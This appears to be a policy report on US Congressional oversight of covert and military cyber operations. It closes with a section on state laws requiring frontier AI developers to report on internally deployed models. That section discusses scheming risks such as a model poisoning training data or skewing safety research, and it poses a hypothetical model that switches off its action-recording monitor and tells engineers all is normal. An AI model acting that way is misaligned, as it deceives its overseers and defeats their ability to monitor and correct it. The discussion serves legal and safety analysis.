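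Section 394 calls these operations "clandestine", but its wording about acknowledgement closely follows the 1991 definition of covert action. Everybody may notice an operation's effects, provided the government intends to hide its own role. The 1991 negotiators had exempted unacknowledged military operations only when the United States would acknowledge the larger operation they belonged to. Section 394 has no such requirement. Hostilities do not have to be near either, because Congress affirmed that the military may act in cyberspace "short of hostilities" and in places where there are none.

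The closing words about operations "as directed" are the section's biggest ambiguity. A Pentagon lawyer could read them as covering any secret cyber operation that the President or the Secretary orders. That would make the other purposes pointless, since one of those two officials must already authorize every operation. A narrower and better reading is that the words describe how a plan comes about, so an operation must still belong to a military plan. Even this reading does not restrict the Pentagon much, because the armed forces keep plans for many wars that may never happen.

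"Associated preparatory actions" is also vague. It probably covers breaking into a building to install software on a computer. Bribing a foreign technician to install it is the kind of recruitment that the Senate Intelligence Committee said in 1991 it thought needed a finding, but the Pentagon can now cite this statutory phrase to argue otherwise.

### What Congress hears afterwards

The law requires several reports to Congress on military cyber operations. The table lists the main ones as of the August 2025 edition of the U.S. Code.

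| What the Pentagon must report | When | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| A sensitive military cyber operation (section 395) | Within 48 hours afterwards | Defense committees |
| Use of an approved cyber capability as a weapon (section 396) | Within 48 hours afterwards | Defense committees |
| Combined results of legal reviews of cyber weapons (section 396) | Every quarter | Defense committees |
| All military cyber operations in the previous quarter (section 394) | Every quarter | Defense committees |
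| Presidential powers over cyber operations delegated to the Secretary, and operational concepts he approves under them (2019 act) | Within 15 days of each delegation or approval | Armed services committees |
| Named operations with cyber effects in the previous year (2019 act) | By 1 March | Defense committees |

A "sensitive military cyber operation" is an offensive or defensive operation by the armed forces intended to have a cyber effect on a foreign terrorist organization or a country, including that country's forces and proxies elsewhere. The term applies only if American forces are not in hostilities with that target, or if the United States has not publicly acknowledged the hostilities.

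The operation must also be risky in at least one way. It meets this test if the Pentagon rates any of these as medium or high: the expected side effects, the intelligence the operation might gain or lose, the probability of political retaliation, or the probability that someone will detect an operation meant to stay hidden. It also meets the test if it actually causes medium or high side effects. The Secretary can add any other operation he thinks appropriate.

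Sections 395 and 396 don't apply to covert action, which has its own notice rules, or to training exercises if every country where the intended effects will occur has consented.

The definition does not cover secretly entering a network only to copy data or to leave software there for a future war, because neither has a "cyber effect" by itself. The defense committees should hear of these operations in a quarterly briefing instead. The definition also leaves out operations against criminal gangs that have no ties to a government and, as is usually the case, are not terrorist organizations. In 2020, when Cyber Command reportedly disrupted TrickBot, a network of infected computers controlled by Russian-speaking criminals, section 395 may have left it to the Secretary whether to give notice.

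The Pentagon also rates the risks itself. An officer who thinks the probability of retaliation is low can avoid the 48-hour notice without hiding anything. The annual report is a partial safeguard, though it leaves out psychological operations, deception and operations Congress has already been notified about.

### Three operations, before and after 2018

Stuxnet was a computer program that damaged centrifuges at Natanz, where Iran enriched uranium. Security researchers discovered it in 2010 after it had spread beyond the plant. The United States has never officially admitted a role. In June 2012 David Sanger of the *New York Times* reported that the United States and Israel had built it, in a program that George W. Bush began and Obama accelerated. By his account, the attackers first sent in software that mapped the plant's controls and sent back the information. Later versions made the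 centrifuges spin at damaging speeds, and the attacks temporarily disabled almost 1,000 of about 5,000.

Under the 1991 rules this was covert action. The government meant to hide its role, there were no open hostilities with Iran, and the sabotage was meant to make war less likely, not to prepare for one that the government would acknowledge. The mapping alone could count as intelligence collection, but it is hard to separate from the sabotage it made possible. Sanger reported that Obama personally authorized successive stages, which is consistent with a finding but does not prove that he signed one.

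Today, the rules for sabotage like that at Natanz would depend on who carried it out. The CIA would still need a finding. Cyber Command could act on the Secretary's authorization if its lawyers relied on the words "as directed" or on an approved plan for war with Iran. A cautious White House might still want a finding, especially if a foreign partner was involved. If the White House treated the sabotage as military, the defense committees would be entitled to written notice, since the risk of retaliation would surely be at least medium. But section 395 requires that notice within 48 hours "following such operation", and the attacks on Natanz went on for years. The Pentagon could argue that the 48 hours begin only when the whole campaign ends. Congress should then get the quarterly briefing before the written notice.

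Operation Glowing Symphony, Cyber Command's campaign against Islamic State's media network, began in November 2016. NPR reported in 2019 that the operators took over accounts the group used to run its websites and publish its magazine, then locked its staff out and deleted files. Later they slowed downloads and caused other faults meant to look like ordinary technical trouble.

The campaign was a traditional military activity even before 2018. A military commander ran it during an openly acknowledged war against Islamic State, and defense officials had announced months earlier that they were attacking the group online. The location of the group's files caused the difficulty. The *Washington Post* reported in 2017 that some were on servers in allied countries, including Germany, and that the CIA, the State Department and the FBI worried about acting there without telling those governments.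 Pentagon officials thought telling them was unnecessary.

Section 394 would make the classification easier, but it does not settle whether to tell Germany. Section 395 might not require notifying Congress, because the United States was in acknowledged hostilities with the target. But section 396 would require notifying Congress if the operators used an approved cyber weapon.

The Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg, used false identities on social media to influence American voters. In February 2019 the *Washington Post* reported that Cyber Command had cut off the company's internet access on the day of the November 2018 midterm elections and for about a day afterward. Trump confirmed in 2020 that he had authorized an attack on the company.

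The 2018 law mattered most in this case. Under the old test, a secret attack on a Russian company probably needed a finding, because no hostilities with Russia were under way or expected. The operation worked by disabling a business in Russia, so a careful Pentagon lawyer would not have relied on the argument that it was meant to protect an election at home and not to influence conditions abroad.

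The law has left little room for dispute since August 2018. Protecting an election from foreign interference online fits section 394's clause on malicious cyber activity. Under a separate provision of the same act, the "National Command Authority" (the President and the Secretary of Defense) may authorize Cyber Command to disrupt an "active, systematic, and ongoing campaign" of cyber attacks on the United States if it determines that Russia, China, North Korea or Iran is conducting one. The provision expressly includes attempts to influence American elections, and it treats the response as a traditional military activity.

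This determination resembles a finding, because someone has to decide that a stated condition exists before the operation begins. But the law does not require anyone to put it in writing or send it to the intelligence committees, which receive only an annual report on the four countries' attacks and on changes in the Pentagon's response. In 2022 Congress added a similar authority to respond to any foreign power attacking the government or critical infrastructure, but only the President can make that determination.

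### Hacking through private companies

On 12 August 2026 Trump signed the White House memorandum *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), which creates a program for vetted companies to hack foreign criminal networks under government control. The program is outside the Pentagon. Two executive directors, one from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security, must approve each operation in writing, according to Help Net Security's *White House authorizes private US companies to hack foreign criminal networks* (2026). They can't approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure anyone, or that would amount to a use of force under international law. The memorandum also covers secret surveillance, including to collect information for later attacks.

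Section 394 doesn't apply, because these are not military operations. If the government means to hide its role in one of them, the operation needs a finding unless another exception covers it, most likely the one for traditional law enforcement. Arresting hackers abroad with a foreign government's help would count as traditional, but it is much less clear that paying a company to break into overseas servers and destroy data would. The administration could also argue that taking down a criminal's server does not influence "political, economic, or military conditions" in any country. That argument is fair for a small gang but weaker for an organization that a foreign government protects.

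In mid-October 2026, the administration had not yet decided how to pay or protect the companies in the program, according to *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

### Speed against a signature

The best argument for the 2018 change is that access to a network does not last. The target may install an update, replace a machine or notice the intruder before lawyers at several agencies have agreed on how to classify the operation. Rudd told the Senate in April 2026 that the United States had carried out more than 8,000 cyber missions in 2025, 25 percent more than in 2020. No President could study each of them. But most of them probably never raised a question of covert action, so the figure is better evidence against requiring a finding for every mission than against requiring one for sabotage.

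Clear rules also have value. Before 2018, an officer planning to block a propaganda website might have to argue about whether hostilities were "anticipated". According to the congressional negotiators, this ambiguity led the Pentagon to avoid proposing secret operations at all, and it did not necessarily produce more oversight. The limit now seems to be capacity. *Pentagon cyber chief* (Otto, 2026) reports Sutton's account that the Pentagon receives far more requests for cyber operations than its forces can carry out.

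The objection is that Congress exempted much more than routine work. The military can now secretly damage property in a country with which the United States is at peace, on the Secretary's authority, without a finding or telling any member of Congress beforehand. The exemption also removes the ban on covert action intended to influence American politics. A separate funding law restricts Pentagon propaganda inside the United States, but it applies a different test.

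Congress gets something close to advance warning in one case. When the Secretary approves a concept of operations under powers the President has delegated, he must send the armed services committees its objectives and a list of the countries involved within 15 days. If the operations start later than that, the committees will know roughly what is coming. This is useful for a long campaign but not for an attack the morning after approval. The intelligence committees do not receive this notice.

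Defenders of the law can fairly argue that cyber operations deserve lighter rules than a raid because most are reversible and kill nobody. But this argument better supports a risk-based threshold than a blanket exemption. Obama's directive had such a threshold, and the August 2026 memorandum has one for private companies, so officials in both parties must have thought the idea workable.

Section 395 already contains most of what Congress would need to write a rule that applies before an operation starts. The Pentagon estimates side effects, intelligence losses and the probability of retaliation when it plans an operation, and the retaliation rating comes from an assessment in the plan. Officials therefore usually know before an operation starts that they will have to notify Congress when it is over. Congress could use the same ratings to require the President's approval for operations rated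 high, or require the notice in advance for any operation that does not have to begin at once.

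## Does telling Congress restrain secret operations?

Earlier notice of risky cyber operations would help only if members of Congress can act on it. The intelligence committees cannot veto a finding, and the defense committees usually hear of an operation after it is over. Notice can still restrain a President. Officials may drop or soften a proposal because they know they will have to explain it. Members may object in private and persuade the White House to change its plans. Congress may refuse to fund an operation, and a President may give one up for fear that someone who objects will expose it.

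The best witness to how telling Congress affects officials is Robert Gates, who worked at the CIA and the White House for decades before he ran the Pentagon. Recalling nearly twenty years of secret meetings in his memoir *From the Shadows* (1996), he thought "some awfully crazy schemes" might have won approval if those present had not expected hard questions from Congress. Gates had little reason to flatter Congress, which had questioned him harshly over Iran-Contra. But he did not identify the schemes in that passage, so nobody can check what stopped them.

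The same problem affects every attempt to judge notice by its record. When a senator talks a President out of an operation, there is no operation to expose, and neither of them may discuss it. When notice fails, the operation goes ahead and has a fair chance of being reported. The known cases therefore probably make notice look weaker than it is. Nobody can tell by how much, and defenders of the system can't cite successes that no one has seen.

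### When Congress pushed back

In July 1975 Gerald Ford approved secret aid to two of the three movements fighting for control of Angola, which was about to gain independence from Portugal. The Soviet Union and Cuba backed the third. The CIA reported the operation to the committees, as the 1974 law required. Senator Dick Clark of Iowa, who led the Senate's panel on Africa, visited the region in August and came home doubting what the CIA had told him, but he could not say so in public.

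The Senate acted only after the press had described the program. By December the CIA had spent about $32 million and exhausted its contingency reserve, and it needed $28 million more. On 19 December, days after a *New York Times* article on the quarrel inside the administration, the Senate voted 54 to 22 to add a ban on further spending to the annual defense appropriations bill. The House agreed in January 1976 by 323 to 99, and Ford signed the bill in February.

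Angola is the clearest case of Congress stopping a covert action, but notice was only one of the causes. Notice gave a few senators time to form doubts. The leak let them argue publicly, and the CIA needed their votes for more money because its reserve was empty. If the reserve had been twice as large, the ban might have come too late to matter.

Committee objections led to a new finding in 1983. Ronald Reagan had signed a finding in December 1981 for operations against Nicaragua's government, and the CIA told the intelligence committees that the aim was to stop weapons from reaching rebels in El Salvador. By 1983 the CIA was supporting an army of thousands that plainly had larger ambitions. In May the Senate Intelligence Committee, which had a Republican majority, refused to fund the program beyond September unless Reagan stated its purpose in a new finding. He signed it on 19 September,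 adding the aim of pressing Nicaragua's government to negotiate.

The committee got a more honest document by objecting and threatening the program's budget, but the operation did not get smaller. The threat was credible because the whole committee knew about the program.

In a later case, one member's objection seems to have been enough to curb an operation. *Time* magazine reported in 2004 that the House Democratic leader, Nancy Pelosi, had objected fiercely to a secret plan to help favored candidates in Iraq's upcoming election, and that the administration had scaled it back. David Ignatius of the *Washington Post* wrote in 2007 that George W. Bush had withdrawn the finding. If these accounts are right, Pelosi made the kind of private objection that Gang of Eight briefings are supposed to allow, and it became public only because someone disclosed it.

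### One sentence about mines

The new Nicaragua finding did not make the CIA more forthcoming. From January to March 1984, people working for the agency mined Nicaraguan harbors, damaging ships from several countries. On 6 April the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the CIA was responsible.

William Casey, the agency's director, had told the Senate committee in March that mines had been placed at three sites, but not who had placed them. He spent one sentence on the subject in a briefing that lasted about two hours. The House committee had heard about the mining at the end of January. Casey could therefore claim that he had informed Congress, even though Barry Goldwater, the Republican who chaired the Senate committee and supported the Contras, had not understood that the CIA was involved.

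Goldwater sent Casey a furious letter. On 10 April the Senate voted 84 to 12 for a nonbinding resolution against the mining. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan resigned as the committee's vice chairman and withdrew his resignation only after Casey apologized. In June Casey signed the agreement on reporting that became known as the Casey Accords, and in October Congress cut off military aid to the Contras.

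The informal 1984 accords did not stop Casey from hiding the Iranian arms sales two years later. However, Cumming notes that the 1991 law codified elements of the accords. They thus helped to produce today's legal duty to report significant changes.

The mining also shows how easily a briefer can technically give notice without making the operation clear. A committee that does not already suspect something may not know which sentence to ask about. Congress punished Casey for this, but only after journalists had explained what his sentence meant.

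### What four members knew

The CIA's interrogation program after 11 September 2001 was a longer test of restricted notice. The fullest account is the summary that the Senate Intelligence Committee published in December 2014, after its staff reviewed more than six million pages of CIA records.

Bush's order of 17 September 2001 let the CIA detain terrorists but did not mention interrogation. In August 2002 the agency began waterboarding a prisoner, Abu Zubaydah. It did not brief the leaders of the two intelligence committees until September. Senator Bob Graham, who chaired the Senate committee, asked for more information. The CIA did not provide it, and its officers noted among themselves that he would leave the committee in January.

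The other senators on the committee learned of the interrogation techniques on 6 September 2006, the day Bush publicly acknowledged the program. By then, 117 of the 119 known prisoners had entered CIA custody. The committee concluded that the CIA gave the committee's leaders inaccurate information before that date and gave the full committee more inaccurate information afterward, including about how interrogators applied the techniques and what they learned from them.

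Most of the committee's Republicans rejected the report. The CIA admitted mistakes but denied that it had systematically misled Congress. Whatever the CIA intended, the restriction lasted for nearly the whole program.

The few members who knew could do little. In February 2003 Representative Jane Harman, the senior Democrat on the House committee, wrote to the CIA's general counsel. She asked whether the President had approved the methods as a matter of policy and urged the agency not to destroy its interrogation videotapes. The CIA destroyed them in November 2005.

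Congress took stronger action after more of its members were told. Within eighteen months of the full committee's first briefing, both chambers had voted to limit the CIA to the interrogation methods in the Army's manual, though Bush vetoed the bill in March 2008. The briefing was not the only cause, since Democrats had won control of Congress between the briefing and the votes. But a committee can't write such a bill while thirteen of its fifteen members don't know the CIA is using other methods.

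Over the same years, the NSA intercepted some Americans' international communications without the warrants that a 1978 law required. Bush authorized this in October 2001. Because the program was intelligence collection, the administration relied mainly on Gang of Four briefings, which DeVine describes as oral, with no written record or notes.

On 17 July 2003, after a briefing on the NSA's warrantless surveillance program, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney by hand because he could not show the letter to a typist. He told Cheney that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and that, without staff or counsel, he could not fully evaluate the program, let alone endorse it. He kept a copy in a sealed envelope in the committee's secure offices. He released it in December 2005, after the *New York Times* had revealed the program, and said that nobody had ever addressed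 his concerns.

Pat Roberts, the committee's Republican chairman, replied that Rockefeller had never raised objections with him and accused him of pretending to be helpless. Roberts had a point, because as vice chairman Rockefeller could have asked to see the President, pressed Roberts or tried to hold up the intelligence bill. But each step would have meant opposing a program he did not fully understand, over a legal question he could not ask a lawyer about.

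The objection that changed the program in those years came from inside the executive branch. In March 2004 senior Justice Department officials concluded that part of it was unlawful and prepared to resign, and Bush altered it. Unlike Rockefeller, they had read the legal opinions, could discuss the program with colleagues, and could draw public attention by resigning.

### Eight years without notice

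On 24 June 2009 CIA director Leon Panetta told both intelligence committees about a program that he had learned of the day before and immediately ended. The CIA had begun it after the attacks of 2001 and, according to press reports, planned to send small teams to kill or capture al Qaeda leaders. The agency had never sent one. Newspapers reported that Vice President Dick Cheney had told the agency not to inform Congress.

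Former officials argued that the program had never gone far enough to require notice. Bush's 2001 order already covered killing al Qaeda's leaders, and the teams had not left the planning stage. Several Democrats on the House committee replied that the CIA had concealed significant actions from them for eight years. Congress did not list the factors that make an undertaking "significant" until the following year.

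A list of factors can't help if officials never mention a program. The intelligence agencies also have wide discretion over activities other than covert action. DeVine reports that, under a 2017 directive, each agency determines for itself which of these activities it must report. Panetta's disclosure depended on his finding the program as a new director and thinking that Congress should know. None of the CIA's three directors between 2001 and his arrival had told the committees.

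### Who got a call before the Iran strikes

The United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on 21 June 2025. The attack was open, and the custom of telling the Gang of Eight beforehand applied. The usual summary is that Donald Trump told Republicans and not Democrats. The corrected CNN report by Ferris and Rimmer, *Trump administration briefed top Republicans before Iran strikes, but not some Democrats*, is more complicated:

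- The administration notified House Speaker Mike Johnson and Senate Majority Leader John Thune, both Republicans, beforehand.
- It called Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, a little less than an hour before the bombing. According to one source, the caller did not name the country.
- It tried several times to reach Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, and briefed him afterward.
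- It told Mark Warner and Jim Himes, the senior Democrats on the intelligence committees, only after the attack.

The White House called these "courtesy calls". A call that does not name the target gives a senator nothing to object to, so it hardly matters for restraint whether Schumer heard an hour before or an hour after. It matters more that the administration informed Johnson and Thune, who both expressed support for the President within minutes of the announcement. Johnson wrote that the danger had outweighed the time Congress would need to act. Partisan notice can help a President prepare his defenders without revealing his plans to people likely to question them.

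In February 2026, before a larger attack on Iran, the administration came much closer to the custom. According to Mint's *What is the Gang of Eight?*, Secretary of State Marco Rubio briefed the group on 24 February. The White House said he called all eight again shortly before the strikes and reached seven. Rubio defended the small number, telling reporters, "We just can't notify 535 people," according to NOTUS.

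The war went ahead after bipartisan notice, just as the 2025 bombing had gone ahead after partisan notice. Briefing Democrats may still make a difference, since we don't know what they told Rubio in private. But four days is little time to change the mind of a President who is already moving forces.

### Why committees rarely look for trouble

Secrecy explains only part of this record. The political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz argued in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984) that members of Congress sensibly avoid "police patrols", the routine inspection of agencies in search of wrongdoing, because patrols take time and most find nothing that voters care about. Members prefer "fire alarms", rules that let citizens and interest groups complain when an agency harms them. Responding to a complaint takes less effort, and the member gets credit from the person who made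 it.

Covert action has almost no "fire alarms", meaning complaints that alert Congress to a problem. The people it harms are usually foreigners, who may not know that the United States is responsible and can't vote for a member of Congress. Fishermen in Nicaragua's mined harbors, for example, had no representative to call. Journalists have therefore raised the alarm instead, over Angola, the mines and warrantless surveillance. The duty to notify Congress is meant to replace the missing alarms with "patrols", in which members look for problems themselves, but this is the kind of oversight they have least reason to do.

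Amy Zegart, a political scientist at Stanford University, puts much of the blame for weak oversight on Congress itself. In *Eyes on Spies* (2011) she argues that overseeing intelligence wins few votes, because the work is secret and hardly any organized groups care about it. Few members arrive with a background in intelligence, and they usually gain expertise through long service, yet both chambers limited how long members could sit on their intelligence committees. The Senate dropped its limit in 2004. The appropriations committees have also kept most of the power over the agencies' budgets, which deprives the intelligence committees of their best means of pressure.

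Her argument fits the mining affair well, since a better informed committee would have asked Casey who had laid the mines. It fits the interrogation program less well. Graham and Harman had been on their committees for years and asked good questions, but they got no answer and had no one they could tell. More expertise would have helped the full committee, but its members did not know about the program.

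Zegart's rule about votes has exceptions. Democrats won both chambers on 3 November 2026, and *After Good Faith* (Curlee 2026) cites polling in which nearly three in four voters called the Iran war a major factor. Voters can punish a President for an open war that goes badly, but they have much less chance to react to a secret operation or to reward a member of Congress who quietly opposed it.

### Is a restricted briefing better than none?

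Critics think restricted briefings can be worse than telling Congress nothing. Suzanne Spaulding, a former CIA lawyer whom Radsan quotes, wrote in 2005 that it was unrealistic to expect members "working alone" to sort out complex legal issues, investigate the facts and draft a response. A lone member also can't hold a vote. Common Dreams argues more broadly that a legislature cannot vote on something its members are forbidden to describe.

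That last claim is slightly too strong, because Congress did vote on Angola and Nicaragua, but it could only because the operations had leaked. The Senate could in theory debate in closed session, and since 1976 its rules have let it vote to release classified information over the President's objection. It has never used that power to overrule a President.

The strongest objection is that notice can protect the executive branch from Congress. In April 2009 Porter Goss, who had chaired the House committee before he became CIA director, wrote in the *Washington Post* that the members briefed on interrogation had understood what the CIA was doing and had supported it. Pelosi said that in September 2002 the CIA had told her only that lawyers considered waterboarding legal, and that it was not using the technique. The CIA's list of briefings indicated that it had told her which techniques it had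 used on Abu Zubaydah. If members who stay silent share responsibility for an operation, an agency has a motive to brief as few of them as possible, tell them as little as it can, and then cite their silence as consent.

Defenders of restricted notice first cite the danger of leaks, which Trump also gave as his reason for telling no member of Congress before the raid on Venezuela. DeVine reports two of their other arguments: the eight can take concerns straight to the President and the leaders of Congress, and they can use rarely tried remedies such as withholding funds. People who run operations are right to worry about each additional person told, because they have to trust that person with agents' lives. Members do sometimes leak, as Senator Patrick Leahy did when he let a reporter see an unpublished draft report on Iran-Contra. He left the intelligence committee afterward, in 1987, although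 the draft was not classified.

Still, there is little public evidence that notifying Congress has wrecked operations. Radsan concludes that the legal checks of the 1970s and later have not damaged the country, "despite the doomsayers". Executive branch officials also leak, and they far outnumber the members of the two committees.

The other defense of notice is that it creates a record. A President who has told eight people cannot easily claim later that nobody knew, and a member who has objected in writing can prove it, as Rockefeller could with his sealed copy. But the record may be wrong or missing. When the CIA published its list of briefings in 2009, Graham checked his notebooks and found that three of the four listed for him had not taken place, and the agency conceded the error. The President's duty to record who received a restricted finding covers only covert action, and DeVine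 describes no equivalent for the Gang of Four's briefings, where the surveillance dispute arose.

The case for notifying only eight members of Congress depends mostly on how long the restriction lasts. For a rescue that will be over by morning, eight is enough, and telling a ninth person adds risk without much more oversight. The interrogation and warrantless surveillance programs each ran for about four years under restricted notice, and leaks or the President's own announcement ended the secrecy. Letting the notified members bring in one cleared lawyer for each committee, similar to what Chesney proposed for military operations, would address Rockefeller's complaint with little risk to secrecy.

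### The committees and the administration in late 2026

Notice to Congress can also stop, as it has at times under the second Trump administration. NDTV's *US Intelligence Sharing On Iran, Other Threats Slowed Under Trump*, a Reuters report from early November 2026, draws on eight current and former officials and people briefed on the matter. Two of them said that lawmakers and their staff briefly stopped receiving reports from the office of the Director of National Intelligence after the June 2025 strikes, and again after the capture of Nicolás Maduro in January 2026. A team under Tulsi Gabbard, then the director, accused lawmakers of leaking. Her office also stopped briefing Congress on threats to elections in 2025. Her successor, Jay Clayton, has resumed those briefings.

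The interrupted reports covered intelligence, not covert action, and the interruptions were short. But they came just after military operations that had divided the parties, when members most needed the information. An administration that suspects leaks can punish the committees immediately by withholding reports, whereas Congress needs months to cut a budget.

Congress did use one strong means of pressure in 2026. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which descends from the program that Rockefeller wrote about, lets the agencies collect foreigners' communications abroad without a warrant, but it expires unless Congress renews it. Senate leaders of both parties were close to a deal when Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing regulator, as acting Director of National Intelligence. Seven Republicans then joined nearly all Democrats to block a long extension (Cappelletti, Jalonick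 and Tucker, 2026, *Republican senators warn surveillance program may lapse after Trump intel pick backlash*). The power lapsed on 12 June.

Even so, the agencies kept collecting. In March the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which supervises the program in secret, had authorized another year of it. International Business Times UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* reports that the court also objected to how the FBI searched for Americans' messages. The law required the administration to publish the ruling or a summary by 13 September. Senators Ron Wyden and Adam Schiff complained on 26 October that it had published neither. The Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, Tom Cotton, and its vice chairman, Warner, had asked for publication months earlier.

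Some members of Congress side with the President on surveillance. In late November, Himes and Warner were pushing to renew the power before the new Congress met, and privacy advocates accused them of ignoring the voters (Sledge 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). Members who work closely with the agencies often come to value what the agencies produce. That can make them better informed overseers but less willing to use the one threat that gets the administration's attention.

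Himes, who heard about the 2025 bombing after it happened, expects to chair the House Intelligence Committee from January 2027. In The Straits Times' *House Democrats to investigate Trump's handling of US spy agencies*, he promised inquiries into the firing of analysts and into covert efforts overseas. According to the same article, the Republican Congress of the previous two years did little to scrutinize the agencies. As chairman, Himes will be entitled to a copy of every signed finding, a right he did not have as the senior Democrat.

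He will also be able to call hearings and demand documents. The Rio Times' *US Democrats' Committee Chairs Take Shape* (2026) notes that a chair cannot force the administration to comply. The White House counsel had already warned Robert Garcia, the Democrat expected to lead the House Oversight Committee, that his planned investigations could amount to "blatant criminality".

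## What must AI developers report about systems they use only internally?

The duty to notify Congress covers what the government does in secret, but private companies can also keep powerful capabilities to themselves. Since 2025, three US states have passed laws requiring frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, to report on systems they use only internally. These reports go to state officials and stay confidential.

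### Systems that outsiders never see

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organization that developed it. Internal deployment may precede release or last for the system's whole life. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it to the public (Pistillo, *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI also appear to have used several of their 2026 models internally before release.

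Stix and colleagues expect the most advanced systems to appear first inside the companies that build them, and some never to be released. Skilled AI researchers are scarce, so a system that does part of their work helps its owner build the next one sooner, and the company may not want to sell that advantage to competitors. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed its staff were on average four times as productive with its Mythos Preview model. That is the company's own figure, but it shows why a developer would use a new model internally before selling it.

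Once a company releases a system, customers complain about it, researchers test it and journalists write about it. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that internal use produces none of these signals. Regulators may not know that a system exists, let alone what it can do.

Internal systems also tend to have fewer safeguards. Kwon and Casper report that developers often use "helpful-only" versions of their models, which comply with any request, because employees are easier to trust than anonymous customers. These systems may be able to change the company's code, start training runs or direct other AI systems.

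The main concern in the literature is loss of control. A model could exceed its instructions or engage in "scheming", covertly pursuing goals that its developer did not intend. Charnock and colleagues warn that if a company used such a model to build its successor, the model could poison the training data, plant vulnerabilities in the code or skew the safety research meant to detect the problem. Outsiders might also steal an internal model.

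Another danger is that an employee with enough access could direct a system toward harmful ends. Stix and colleagues also feared that a company whose research suddenly accelerated could accumulate economic and political power without anyone outside noticing, and that this could disrupt democratic institutions. These were hypothetical scenarios, and Stix and colleagues acknowledged that there was no public evidence either way on whether companies scrutinize their internal systems less carefully.

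### Three state laws

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025 (text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", which have more than $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates.

The law requires a public report on each new model that a company deploys, but it defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. A model used only inside the company therefore does not trigger the report. A large developer must still publish a framework that describes how it manages catastrophic risk, including the risk from models that circumvent oversight inside the company. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable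 schedule that it sets.

"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of the following:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight;
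- a model evading the control of its developer or user.

Developers must report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Each penalty is at most 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any company that qualifies as a large developer.

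Legislators narrowed the bill to meet its opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). They dropped independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, and lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million. They also removed assessments of internal models from the public disclosure requirements, which is why the summaries go confidentially to the Office of Emergency Services.

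New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of California's definitions but is stricter in several ways. Developers can depart from the three-month schedule only if a new office in the Department of Financial Services agrees. They must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it happened or having good reason to believe it did. The maximum penalty rises to $3 million for repeat violations.

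New York also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement names the company's owners and contacts but not its models. A company that fails to file can owe $1,000 a day.

Illinois followed when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law also takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) says that developers must regularly send the state's emergency management agency summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must also report incidents to the agency and the Attorney General and, from 2028, pass an annual independent audit, which neither California nor New York requires.

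The table compares these laws with the European Union's rules, which reach internal use less directly.

| Rules | In force | Who receives reports | Regular report on internal use | Deadline for reporting incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Yes | Office of Emergency Services | Summaries every three months, or on the developer's own reasonable schedule | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger |
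| New York RAISE Act | From January 2027 | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Summaries every three months, or on a schedule the office accepts | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger |
| Illinois SB 315 | From January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Emergency management agency; the Attorney General also receives incident reports | Regular summaries | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger |
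| EU AI Act and code of practice | Since August 2025 for general-purpose models | The European Commission's AI Office | A general safety framework; detailed reports depend on market release | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

### When a model switches off its monitor

Suppose a large developer with offices in California and New York gives its engineers a new model in February 2027 that it doesn't plan to release. In March it lets the model start training runs without human approval. In April the model switches off a program that records its actions and reports to the engineers that everything is normal.

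The company doesn't have to publish a report on the model, because no third party has it. If the company assessed the catastrophic risk before giving the model to its engineers, it must summarize that assessment for both states. It doesn't have to give separate notice of the change in March, and it decides whether that change altered the risk enough to need another assessment.

If a model switches off its monitor, that may be a critical safety incident. The definition includes a model that deceives its developer to subvert monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this behavior. But the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". If the company thinks it does, it has 72 hours to tell New York and 15 days to tell California. If the company decides that the model was only trying to save computing time, it may not have to report the incident.

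The other kinds of critical safety incident all require actual harm. Loss of control of a model or theft of its weights, the numbers that determine how it works, counts only if it causes death or injury. A developer whose most dangerous model was stolen would have no duty under this definition to report the theft until someone was hurt. This was another result of narrowing the California bill.

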